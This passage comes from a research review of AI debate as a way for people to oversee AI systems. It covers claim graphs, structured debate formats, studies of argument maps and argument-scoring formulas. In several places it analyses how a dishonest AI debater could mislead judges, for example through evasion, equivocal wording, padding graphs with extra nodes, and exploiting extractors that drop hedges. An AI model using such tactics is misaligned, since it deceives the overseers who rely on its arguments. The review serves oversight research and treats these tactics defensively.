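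| Hedge | "probably" | Kept | It is part of what the speaker claims |
| Choice of argument | Volume of air, not weight of ice | Kept | It is content |

These outcomes depend on a careful extractor. *CREDENCE* requires one assertion per claim, full coverage of the sentence, no lost names and no near-duplicates. None of these requirements concerns vocabulary, so an extractor could meet all four and still write "gaseous phase." Vivid detail can also be evidence, as the heel marks in the carpet were in the story of the stolen necklace. The extra reason that Liu and colleagues put into their verbose speeches would become another node.

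Converting the speech to a graph leaves its most damaging part, the argument itself, intact. Nodes 2 and 4 are true and node 3 may well be, but node 1 is false. The argument wrongly assumes that nothing fills the space the air leaves behind. The speaker never states this assumption, so a faithful extractor doesn't create a node for it. An opponent can use the graph to see where to object, but a judge who doesn't know the physics sees three plausible statements supporting a wrong answer, perhaps in a form that looks more logical than the speech did.

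Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest debaters break the problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer.

### Why OpenAI's researchers gave up free text

In the OpenAI experiments, people debated in place of AI systems. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. Free-text debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on the task and could interact with the debaters.

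Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or complained that they were too vague to answer. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side stalled by asking what that meant, then asked its own question. Judges struggled to track which objections had been answered. Both sides often just repeated slightly different versions of their most compelling point.

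Barnes and colleagues had the debaters write something close to a claim graph. Each round starts with both sides simultaneously stating a position and two to four supporting claims. Each side has 250 characters for all of this, then another 250 to object to the other's claims or to how they fit together. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and the process repeats until no challenges remain or the debate reaches a set depth. The judge decides the whole debate based on the final round.

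Their example is a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The honest debater says eight and the dishonest one says nine. The next round is about the primes up to 10, and the one after that is about the primes between 5 and 10, which the judge can count. In the ice debate, the objection that the melted ice fills the space would get its own round, and the speaker could not change the subject back to the bubble.

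These rules stop a debater from dodging a claim, but not from defending it in confident, technical language. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes proposed separate remedies for rhetoric, such as monitors who watch for suspicious arguments and bans on particular kinds of persuasion.

Filan also asked whether free text had failed only because people find it hard to follow. Barnes thought the problem was more fundamental. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, even a very careful reader who knows no physics can't tell which accusation to pursue, though the physicists can. Barnes described a rule that uses this knowledge by letting a debater give up a little of its score to choose where the debate goes next. An honest debater regains the points by reaching a real mistake, while a dishonest one keeps losing points and finds nothing.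 If Barnes is right, this kind of structure would be useful even with judges who weren't swayed by style.

Claim graphs removed the long speeches, but wording could still decide a debate because the 250-character limit left little room for definitions. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, and so the water spills over. The debater could defend the first step by using "the iceberg" to mean only the remaining ice, which does displace more water than before, and then switch to meaning the ice and the air together if the opponent challenged the second step.

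The researchers' remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made the claim, before it was clear which meaning would help the opponent. This is possible with AI systems, but human debaters can only approximate it.

The evidence for these rules is informal. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. The team set aside its planned statistical comparisons in favor of quicker trials, so the case for structure is based on problems the researchers saw in free text, not on a measured gain in accuracy.

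### The case for keeping the speeches

Michael and colleagues instead recommend that debaters in future debates write free text with evidence embedded in it, and that the judge decide on the basis of the entire transcript. They don't argue for this choice directly, but their pilot experiments suggest some reasons. Limits shorter than 750 characters sometimes made it hard to write a coherent and complete argument, and OpenAI's debaters had a third of that. After the opening statements, Michael and colleagues had the debaters take turns so that the debate would keep a consistent thread and be easier for the judge to follow, and cutting speeches into nodes breaks that thread.

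The debate format addresses evasion and framing in other ways. Opening statements are simultaneous, so neither side frames the question first. The judge's questions and the verified quotations make it harder to dodge a point, and the judge could also require the debaters to respond to every claim.

Judges of their human debates were right 84 percent of the time, which left about 25 mistakes. The researchers went through these and tagged each with one or more causes:

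| Cause of the mistake | Share of mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|
| Honest debater did not present important evidence | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% |
| Judge relied on superficial behavior | 13% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% |

Eight percent is only about two debates. If the tags are right, removing style would have prevented few of the mistakes. A graph might have helped more with the unanswered arguments, since it would show an attack with no reply. But the tags may understate style's influence. Few of the judges in the detective debates could say which side the researchers had manipulated, and a researcher rereading a transcript might also miss why a judge was convinced.

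The two teams' experiences are easier to reconcile than their recommendations. When a debater is evasive about a story, the opponent can quote the line that settles the matter, but there is no such line to quote when someone misunderstands displacement. Michael and colleagues list evidence and judge interaction among the differences between the two projects. OpenAI's early judges could also interact with the debaters, so the quotations are the more likely explanation. Free text may be good enough when the judge can settle a dispute by looking something up, and structure may be more valuable when the dispute depends on a chain of reasoning. Neither team tested this by running the same questions in both formats.

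### Who writes the nodes

The ice graph is plainly worded because a neutral writer produced it. In OpenAI's structured debates, the debaters wrote their own claims, and an AI debater trained to win would learn which wording judges prefer. Such a debater could write node 2 as "Trapped gas exerts volumetric displacement on the surrounding fluid" or "The trapped air shoves the water upward." A character limit leaves less room for persuasive wording but doesn't remove the incentive to use it. However, letting debaters write the nodes prevents others from misreporting their claims and lets opponents hold them to their exact words.

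An independent extractor has no stake in the result and can write both sides' nodes in the same plain style. The risk is that it will omit or distort something. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, using GPT-4o for all of them:

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the source | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out |
|---|---|---|---|
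| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

The last column comes closest to measuring how much style an extractor removes. Words like "iconic" count as unverifiable, but so do opinions and advice. SAFE and DnD, which have no instructions for sentences without factual claims, kept most of the unverifiable material. VeriScore removed nearly all of it but also lost 44 percent of the verifiable content. Claimify did well on both measures but still missed about one in eight verifiable elements. Stronger models may miss fewer. In *Peerify*'s comparison, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini extracted claims much better than the small model Qwen3-4B, mainly because they overlooked fewer claims.

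In a debate, the extractor could omit the rebuttal. If it leaves out the statement that melted ice fills the space, the graph contains nothing to counter the false answer. The Copilot answers also came from a system with no incentive to mislead an extractor, while a trained debater might learn to write sentences that are stronger as nodes than in the speech.

Checking an extractor's work conflicts with removing style. Bąba and Chudziak recommend that ordinary software first confirm that the text of every node occurs in the source. This check is fast, gives the same answer every time and stops an extractor from inventing claims. But a graph that passes it is made of the speaker's own words, including the jargon. If the extractor may paraphrase, a person or model must again judge whether each node is faithful, and can get it wrong. *AgenticFinBench* combines the two approaches by rewording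 each claim and linking it to the original passage, but a judge who follows the link to check the rewording will still see the speaker's style.

### How hedges disappear

Language models often turn hedged statements into flat facts when they summarize or rewrite a text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports to rewrite. One report mentioned a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and a model's paraphrase presented it as the explanation. When the models paraphrased scientific findings, 37.5 to 64 percent of the paraphrases differed from the original in how certain they were. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

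Another model made these comparisons of certainty. Its ratings matched the consensus of a group of human readers better than the average reader's did, but the readers agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact rates are uncertain. The direction fits an earlier result. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that the odds of a summary containing a sweeping conclusion were nearly five times as high when models wrote it as when people summarized the same medical papers.

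Neither study tested claim extraction, and Belem and colleagues deliberately kept their main instructions simple. An extractor's instructions can be stricter, as in *AgenticFinBench*, which requires each claim to preserve "all material qualifiers." But the prompts Belem and colleagues tried to prevent the problem only reduced it. Splitting, rewriting and merging claims also give a model several chances to drop the same qualifier. With medical sentences, a version of Claude 4.5 had raised the certainty in 20 percent of cases after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

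Losing "probably" from node 3 would do little harm, because the right answer doesn't depend on where in the ice the air is. The loss matters more when the evidence is uncertain. A dishonest debater could exploit it by using hedges that the extractor reliably deletes, so that the judge reads a flat assertion while the original speech still looks careful.

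## Experiments with people who read argument maps instead of prose

Turning speeches into a claim graph is useful only if judges read the graph differently from the speeches. In several experiments, researchers have presented similar arguments as prose and as diagrams to test whether the format changes people's judgments. None used AI debates, but they show how explicit links between claims can help a reader.

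### A political argument in two formats

People often judge a political argument by whether they like its conclusion. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, participants rated good and bad arguments on eight political topics. Their agreement with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did.

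Cullen and Sharma (2018) suggest in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study* that prose makes this problem worse. They compare following an argument in prose to playing chess in one's head. Readers can't keep track of the whole argument, so they judge a simplified summary of it, and those who dislike the conclusion may summarize it unfairly. A map that displays the argument's structure should leave readers less to reconstruct.

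To test this, Cullen and Sharma adapted an essay by Hrishikesh Joshi on the morality of border walls into an argument for a wall on the southern US border. They randomly gave readers either a prose version or a map with the same content, in which color, lines and shapes showed how the claims fit together. They recruited readers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, because workers there lean liberal and they wanted readers who were inclined to reject the conclusion. The readers gave their views on the wall before and after reading, and took a comprehension quiz that determined their bonus.

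Among readers of the prose, opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did. Among readers of the map, prior attitude did not predict the rating. The gap between supporters and opponents differed significantly between the two formats (F(1,184) = 11.5, p = .001). Opponents who read the map rated the argument 0.63 standard deviations higher than opponents who read the prose (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 1.1).

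To test whether readers were simply impressed by the look of a diagram, Cullen and Sharma made a jumbled map by moving the claims around without regard to logic. It looked much like the original but contained no argument. Opponents gave it an average of 3.6 and supporters 4.8, and the researchers found no significant difference from the prose on any measure. The jumbled map also had colors, boxes and short blocks of text, so these can't explain the original map's effect by themselves.

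The control doesn't rule out that a well-ordered diagram may raise ratings because it is easy to follow, whether or not the argument is sound. Testing that would require a bad argument in a well-ordered map, but this study used only one argument. Oddly, readers also rated a jumble about as highly as coherent prose. Perhaps they took in little of the prose argument's structure, as Cullen and Sharma's theory predicts, or perhaps a rating of how intelligent an argument is doesn't measure the quality of its reasoning very well.

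Readers of the map showed less bias but were no less persuaded. On a seven-point scale, opponents' support for the wall rose by 0.28 points after they read the map and by 0.06 after they read the prose. This difference is uncertain because its confidence interval just touches zero. Opponents' feelings changed more clearly, as they became slightly happier about the idea of a wall after reading the map and slightly less happy after reading the prose.

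This is an improvement when the argument is sound, but a map that helps people take an unwelcome argument seriously could do the same for a clear argument that is wrong, such as the one about the melting ice. The border wall question also has no known correct answer to check readers against, so the study shows that they became less partisan but not that they became more accurate. In an AI debate, both sides would appear as maps. If the format made both arguments more convincing by the same amount, the effects would cancel, as the style terms do for two equally impressive debaters.

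Some of the other results come from small subgroups. Cullen and Sharma gave readers a test of cognitive reflection, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Among readers who did badly on it, opponents of the wall judged its supporters less harshly after reading the map than after reading the prose. The estimated difference is large (0.87 standard deviations), but the interval is wide, from 0.20 to 1.53.

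Sharma and Cullen posted the work in September 2018 as a brief report on initial research. They planned to repeat it with other arguments and to put extra load on readers' memory, which should shrink the map's advantage if their theory is right. No later or published version seems to have appeared, so the result rests on one argument and about 190 readers across the prose and proper-map conditions.

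### Finding mistakes in an AI's reasoning

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people puzzles with known answers, along with an AI's explanation of an answer that was sometimes wrong. This is closer to a debate judge's task, because the reader has to decide whether to accept reasoning that may be faulty.

For each puzzle, GPT-5.4 first built an argument map of premises, conclusions, supports and objections. The system then used that map to produce a text and an interactive diagram. The text had headings and bullet points, like an ordinary chatbot answer. Each box in the diagram showed a condensed statement, and the full wording appeared when the reader pointed at it. Readers could also collapse branches they didn't need.

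Participants answered each puzzle alone, read the explanation and then gave a final answer. Each person did 15 puzzles, five of which came with an explanation of a wrong answer. Some participants got word puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. Others got visual puzzles modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which they had to find the figure that completed a pattern. Within each group, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned people to the text or the diagram.

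The diagram helped with the word puzzles and did harm with the visual ones. The table gives the change from text to diagram in percentage points, where it was statistically significant:

| What participants did | Word puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong AI answer | −14.4 | not significant |
| Replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Rejected a right AI answer | not significant | +18.6 |
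| Accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones | not significant | −16.5 |

The benefit for word puzzles appeared on the hard ones, where the diagram reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 19.9 points and raised correction of errors by 18.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit structure helps only when the reasoning is demanding enough. But each participant saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong explanation, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit on easy puzzles.

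These figures also make the diagram look more useful than it was overall. On hard word puzzles, the share of all answers that participants rightly accepted or rejected rose by only 5.7 points with the diagram, which was not quite significant (p = .064). Most of the explanations were correct even on these puzzles, and the diagram gave no advantage with the correct ones.

Much of the contrast between the two tasks may come from the kinds of mistakes in the explanations. Wang and colleagues examined a sample of wrong explanations and found that those for word puzzles tended to draw a false conclusion from true statements. A diagram makes the bad step easier to find because it puts the conclusion next to the statements it is supposed to follow from. Explanations of visual puzzles more often contained false statements about the picture, which a reader can catch only by looking at the picture.

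Wang and colleagues also suggest that the diagram made people feel they understood the visual puzzles, so they didn't check the answers. Participants spent about 28 seconds on each visual puzzle with the diagram and 37 with the text. But misplaced trust doesn't explain the results well. People who used the diagram weren't significantly more likely to follow wrong answers, but they rejected right ones much more often. They may instead have found the diagram less useful.

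On word puzzles, the diagram mainly helped people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The others showed no reliable difference between the formats. Across both kinds of puzzle, people who scored higher on this trait showed a larger drop in following wrong answers with the diagram, but also a larger rise in rejecting right ones. Some of the apparent skill at catching errors may therefore be general suspicion.

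The word puzzles were also easier to check than most debates would be, because each puzzle contained all the facts a reader needed to test every step. A debate judge usually lacks some of the facts needed to check an argument.

### How much of the gain comes from the graph

A diagram also breaks an argument into short pieces, which may help readers whether or not there are links between them. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared a graph with other ways of breaking up the text. They asked 125 people to check ten AI solutions to school mathematics problems and to identify the faulty step in any solution that was wrong. Each person used one of four formats:

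| Format | Errors detected | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The interactive text was still a series of sentences, but readers saw one step at a time. Each quantity had its own color, and a summary of the problem stayed on the screen. This format accounts for 7 of the 12 points by which the graph beat plain text. The remaining 5 points are a better estimate of what the nodes and links contributed. Nine in ten solutions in the researchers' collection contained a planted error, so the study provides little evidence on whether a graph makes people reject good reasoning.

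*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several formats on matched problems and found that plain step-by-step reasoning was better for detecting and locating errors. Readers' preferences did not match how well they verified the answers.

The comparison matters for debate because interactive text is much easier to produce than a claim graph. Software can display a speech one sentence at a time without identifying which claims support or attack others, so it can't mislabel a link or drop a rebuttal. This format would also keep every persuasive phrase.

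### Reading effort and preference

Participants in *Graphionale* preferred the format that helped them less. On word puzzles, the diagram helped them catch errors, but they found it more demanding, less usable and less satisfying than the text. On visual puzzles, they did worse with the diagram and again found it more demanding, but rated it more satisfying, engaging and helpful.

Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the diagram for word puzzles. "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic," one person wrote, adding that they then stopped trusting the AI. About 23 percent of the people who used the diagram for word puzzles tied their confidence in it to the accuracy of the AI's reasoning, compared with 6 percent for visual puzzles. Exposing mistakes makes a display useful to a judge but can also make it unpleasant to use. Others complained about too many branches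 and asked for fewer nodes and shorter chains of reasoning.

*On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (Mardah, Wysocki and colleagues, 2023) tested a format closer to a debate. In the study, 25 postgraduate students read arguments for and against a position, first as text on one topic and then as a graph on another. They reported much less mental effort with the graph, and 21 liked the graph while 9 liked the text. But they spent longer on the graph (a median of 13 minutes 5 seconds, compared with 11 minutes 13 seconds for the text). They did not remember its claims significantly better, and the format made no significant difference to how far they changed their positions.

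The text always came first, so some of the preference for the graph may reflect practice or novelty. Some of the extra time spent on the graph also went to giving ratings, because it had sliders for the relevance of each main claim and the reader's agreement with it, while the text had a single slider for the whole argument.

Side by side, the results show no consistent relation between what readers like and what helps them:

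| Task | Performance with the graph | Format readers liked better |
|---|---|---|
| Checking word puzzles | Caught more errors | Text |
| Checking visual puzzles | Worse | Graph |
| Checking school mathematics | Caught more errors, faster | Graph |
| Weighing arguments for and against | Slower, no clear gain | Graph |

Asking judges which format they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one for AI debate. Asking them how much effort each format takes is no better, because participants in *Graphionale* found the diagram more demanding on both kinds of puzzle but did better with it on only one.

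Building or extending a graph takes more work than reading one. In *Socratrees* (Jeuris, 2018), 14 users of a website for structured discussion completed a survey. All recognized that the structure could give a clearer overview of an argument, but contributing to one remained a complex task. In *Text vs graphs in argument analysis* (2021), 20 people analyzed political debates with text and graph editors, and each type of editor had advantages. AI debaters could write their own nodes, so the effort of writing matters less for AI debate than the effort of reading.

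### Whether diagrams help people weigh attacks

A judge reading a claim graph also has to work out how an attack affects a claim and what happens when someone answers the attack. In the vacation debate, most people would say that Bob's reply about the expedited service restores at least some of the strength his proposal lost to Alice's passport objection. Logicians call this reinstatement.

One simple formula for scoring arguments, known as the h-categorizer, shows how this works:

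strength = 1 / (1 + total strength of the attackers)

An argument without attackers has a strength of 1, so before Bob replies, Alice's objection has a strength of 1 and the proposal has a strength of 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. Bob's reply reduces the objection's strength to 1/2, which raises the proposal's strength to 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The formula doesn't account for supporting claims or the content of the arguments.

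Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested whether people follow some related principles. After a short tutorial on arguments and attacks, 98 master's students in Belgrade rated the strength of arguments in 16 small disputes. One group of 41 read only the text, and another group of 57 also saw a diagram of the attacks. These were the average rates at which they followed each principle:

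| Principle | What it requires | Text only | Text and diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void precedence | An unattacked argument is stronger than an attacked one | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| Maximality | An unattacked argument gets the highest rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Independence | Unrelated arguments don't affect a ranking | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity within tasks | Arguments in equivalent positions get equal ratings | 71.5% | 91.4% |
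| Anonymity between tasks | Disputes with the same pattern of attacks get the same ranking | 24.9% | 63.5% |

The group with diagrams did better on all 44 items in the test, and the difference was significant on 27 of them.

*Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation* (Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues, 2024) found no such benefit in a much larger study of 1,048 people. Each participant rated three short arguments. In one version, the first argument was that it won't rain, the second was that there are clouds, and the third was that clouds of this type don't produce rain. Under the reinstatement principle, the first argument should end up stronger than the second, because the third answers the objection.

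Only 10 to 17 percent of participants in each group gave ratings that fit the principle, and adding a diagram made no significant difference. Participants followed void precedence more often, at rates of 44 to 70 percent, but again the diagram did not help.

The content did make a difference. Other participants read a dispute about whether natural water is healthier than water produced in a laboratory. Petrović and colleagues chose this topic because many people prefer whatever seems natural. The odds of following void precedence were 71 percent lower with this topic than with the rain example, and participants gave lower ratings to the unattacked argument that the two kinds of water are chemically identical. The diagram did not significantly reduce the topic's effect. It showed the attacks between arguments, but participants read the same words with or without it.

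Petrović and colleagues suggest that the lack of a tutorial may explain why their result conflicts with the earlier one. Their participants were not taught what the arrows meant and took an average of 100 seconds to complete the whole questionnaire. A programming error also made the four groups unequal, ranging from 116 to 400 people. This reduced the study's statistical power, but it should still have detected a benefit as large as the 26 points that Vesic and colleagues found for void precedence.

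*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) supports part of this explanation. In a second experiment, diagrams again improved compliance with some of the original principles, and a brief tutorial helped with several. People who didn't receive a diagram did better if they drew one themselves. But diagrams did not help with reinstatement. A little training may therefore help readers use a diagram to see which claims are under attack, but not lead them to restore a claim once someone answers the attack.

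That could be a serious problem in AI debate, where an honest debater often has to answer misleading objections. If judges trust a claim less after an objection and don't regain that trust after a good reply, a dishonest debater gains from raising objections even when the honest debater refutes them.

The reinstatement results may, however, reflect how well participants thought each statement was justified, which a debate judge should also assess. The claim that it won't rain gives no reason, while the other two arguments do. On average, participants rated the bare claim lowest, the argument about clouds higher and the reply highest.

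How well people follow these principles is therefore a poor measure of how accurately they judge claims. Under maximality, a false claim would get the highest rating if the opponent had no room to answer it. Vesic and colleagues suspect that this principle is too strong, since readers may have their own good reasons to doubt an unattacked claim. Anonymity between tasks requires people to rank arguments by their pattern of attacks and ignore their content, so someone who notices better evidence in one dispute than in another can fail the test.

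The diagrams also showed readers which arguments the researchers had decided attacked which, while readers without diagrams had to infer this from the text. Some of the improvement in 2022 may have come from readers accepting the researchers' interpretation. A debate judge might accept an extractor's links just as readily, even when they are wrong.

### Explicit structure without a change of style

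These experiments are better evidence about explicit structure than about persuasive style. Cullen and Sharma gave both groups the same argument, and Wang and colleagues produced their text and diagram from a single map, so confident or technical wording in the source could reach readers of either format. To test whether a claim graph reduces the influence of such wording, researchers would have to vary the wording as well as the format.

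The condensed boxes in *Graphionale* are a partial exception because they hid some of the wording. But readers could still see the full statements, and the underlying explanations came from a model that had no incentive to persuade anyone. The study also can't separate the effect of shorter statements from that of visible links, and it doesn't show how much of the 8.6-point shift in Liu and colleagues' detective debates would disappear if judges read graphs.

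Neither Cullen and Sharma nor Wang and colleagues included an opposing debater, so readers had to find any mistakes themselves. A diagram may add less in an AI debate than it did in *Graphionale* if a good opponent would already have pointed out the faulty step in prose.

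## How wording and node count affect a machine's verdict on a graph

People who read an argument map still read the words in its boxes, so persuasive wording can influence them. A stricter approach assigns every node a number and uses a formula to combine the numbers along the links into a verdict. Tone and jargon can still affect the numbers assigned to the nodes, though not how the formula combines them, and a debater can also change the result by adding nodes.

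### How DF-QuAD computes a verdict

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) is a claim graph in which a function τ gives each node a base score from 0 to 1, its initial strength. A scoring rule then computes each node's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its supporters and attackers.

One of the most popular rules is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago and colleagues published in 2016. It combines the supporters' strengths s₁, s₂, … into one number and does the same with the attackers' strengths a₁, a₂, …:

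support = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

attack = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

If each strength were the probability that an independent reason holds, each total would be the probability that at least one of the reasons holds. With no supporters, support is 0, and likewise for attack. The difference between the totals moves the node's base score *b* toward 1 or toward 0:

if support is greater: strength = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (support − attack)

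otherwise: strength = *b* − *b* × (attack − support)

The calculation starts with the nodes with no supporters or attackers, whose strength is their base score. It ends at the root, which is the answer under debate.

Suppose that in the vacation debate the root, "You should go to Bali," has a base score of 0.5. Its supporter, "Bali is warmer than Alaska," has 0.5, and Alice's objection about the passport has 0.6. The attack is stronger by 0.1, so the root ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If the system accepts only answers that end above 0.5, Bob loses. He could reverse the verdict in several ways:

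| Bob's case | Support | Attack | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reason at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| The same reason in more confident words, now scored 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Three weaker reasons at 0.4 each | 0.784 | 0.6 | 0.592 |
| One reason at 0.5, plus a reply at 0.5 to Alice's objection | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

Bob might split his one reason into three weaker ones by saying that Bali has warmer beaches, warmer seas and warmer evenings. This would help him almost as much as answering Alice's objection.

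### What extra nodes are worth

When the root starts at 0.5, the verdict depends only on whether support or attack is greater. We can compare them by giving each node a weight of −ln(1 − strength) and adding up the weights on each side. Alice's objection, at 0.6, weighs 0.92. A supporting reason at 0.1 weighs only 0.105, but nine of them weigh 0.95, which is enough to outweigh her objection.

Under DF-QuAD, an extra supporting node never lowers the root's strength. If the opponent refutes a weak node, the node's strength falls to 0 at worst, which leaves the root as strong as it was before the node was added. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) notes that the rule satisfies monotonicity but not strict monotonicity, so more support sometimes makes no difference. For example, if one supporter already has a strength of 1, further supporters add nothing. A human judge may think less of a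 speaker who pads a good case with poor reasons, but DF-QuAD does not penalize padding.

Extra nodes can also produce a wrong verdict even when every score is fair. In the melting-ice graph, the three statements supporting the false answer are all probably true. Suppose each gets 0.9. DF-QuAD treats them as independent reasons and computes a support of 0.999. Even if the correct reply gets 0.95, the root ends at about 0.52 and the false answer wins. The three statements really form a single argument, with a strength of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. Scoring them that way would leave the root at 0.39.

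Choosing another formula doesn't solve the problem. The quadratic energy rule adds up the strengths on each side, takes the difference *E* and moves the root by a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the distance to 0 or 1. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) shows that this rule depends less on any single node. One attacker of strength 1 takes a neutral root to 0 under DF-QuAD but only to 0.25 under quadratic energy. In Bob's case, the rule gives 0.495 with the original reason, 0.505 with the confident wording and 0.632 with the three weaker reasons. The verdicts are the same as before, and Bob gains even more by splitting the reason.

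Counting only the strongest node on each side would remove the incentive to pad the graph, but it would also leave out a second independent piece of evidence, which ought to count.

### Where the base scores come from

The best-known system of this kind is the argumentative language model (ArgLLM), which Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores the strength of each, and DF-QuAD computes the verdict from these visible scores. A user who disagrees can change a score or add an argument and see the effect, which Freedman and colleagues call contestability. This helps an honest critic, but it also lets a debater work out which changes will win.

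In their example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the opposing one scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, it would have ended at only 0.575, so the model must have given it a base score of about 0.7. Most of the final score therefore came from this base score rather than from the arguments.

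*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to rate each argument's relevance, factuality and ambiguity. This stops a model from grading its own work, but the scorer still reads the argument's wording, which could affect its ratings.

How much those words matter is uncertain, and Bob's jump from 0.5 to 0.7 is an assumption. The main experiments with ArgLLMs and MArgE measure how often the verdict is right, not how a node's score changes when someone rewrites it in a more confident or technical tone. The nearest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues' tests of models that rated single answers. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the largest average shifts were about 0.03 upward for favorable surface cues and 0.10 downward for unfavorable ones. Raising Bob's score by 0.03 would not save his case, but lowering the score of Alice's objection by 0.10 would bring the two sides level.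 These are averages for ordinary cues, however, and a debater trained against a particular scorer might find wording with a larger effect.

Giving every node the same base score removes the effect of wording. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* uses 0.5 for all arguments, but acknowledges that their real initial strengths could depend on outside knowledge or rhetorical cues. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) gives each speaker's argument 0.2. With equal scores, however, the number of nodes becomes decisive. If neither side replies to the other's points, three supporters at 0.2 beat two attackers at 0.2, regardless of their content.

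Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that an argument's base score could rise with the number of times it comes up. Repetition by different members of a parliament shows how widely they share a view, but in a debate between two AI systems, the same rule would reward a debater for repeating itself.

The verdict depends on the links as much as the scores. If an extractor recorded Alice's objection as support, Bob's total support would be 0.8 and the root would rise from 0.45 to 0.90. Even experts disagree about such labels. When Cunningham and colleagues had specialists in European Union politics label pairs of arguments as attack, support or neither, the specialists agreed on 76.6 percent of the pairs.

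### Scoring attacks instead of claims

*GRASP* proposes a method that doesn't need base scores. A model reads every pair of arguments in both orders and rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the first attacks the second. A formula then extends the h-categorizer by giving an argument credit for its defenders, the arguments that attack its attackers:

strength = (1 + β × total defense) / (1 + α × total attack)

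α and β set the weights of attack and defense. The method repeats the calculation until the strengths stop changing, then ranks the arguments.

Six model judges agreed with one another much more under this method than when they ranked the arguments directly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, average agreement rose from 0.34 to 0.62 for separately written arguments and from 0.31 to 0.63 for ten-turn debates. Explaining the ranking criterion to the judges did not have the same effect, and in the ten-turn debates it reduced agreement to 0.06.

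The verdict therefore depends less on which model judges. It may still depend on style, because all six judges could be swayed by the same wording, and the main experiments did not test reworded arguments.

Judges can also agree on an odd choice. One set of 40 arguments concerned whether young people's votes should count for more. Under the formula, all six judges had the argument that secure blockchain platforms could handle the weighted votes in their top three. When the same judges ranked the arguments directly, they placed it between 17th and 39th. *GRASP* presents such cases as evidence that the formula finds important arguments that direct ranking misses. But the attacks on this argument were weak, averaging 0.17 in one judge's ratings, and it may have ranked highly only because little else in the debate contradicted it. If so, a debater could gain by making irrelevant claims that nobody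 bothers to dispute.

### Defenses against padding and loaded wording

The most direct defense against padding is to merge nodes that repeat the same claim. MArgE collects arguments from several small models, so duplicates are common, and it can merge any two that another model rates as similar enough in meaning. Merging lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average. None of the models was padding its case on purpose, so this result reflects ordinary use and doesn't test whether merging helps against a debater that pads. Such a debater could make each copy just different enough to avoid being merged, as Bob does with his beaches, seas and evenings.

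A limit on the number of nodes is harder to get around. MArgE allows each model at most three arguments about any claim. If both sides in a debate have the same limit and reach it, neither can win by having more nodes, although they can still compete over wording. But an honest debater can run out of room, as Kovařík and Carey found in feature debate.

Strict scoring also makes padding less effective. In one of Ng and colleagues' examples, the scorer gave two made-up arguments 0.05 each. A debater would need 18 arguments that weak to outweigh one attacking argument scored 0.6.

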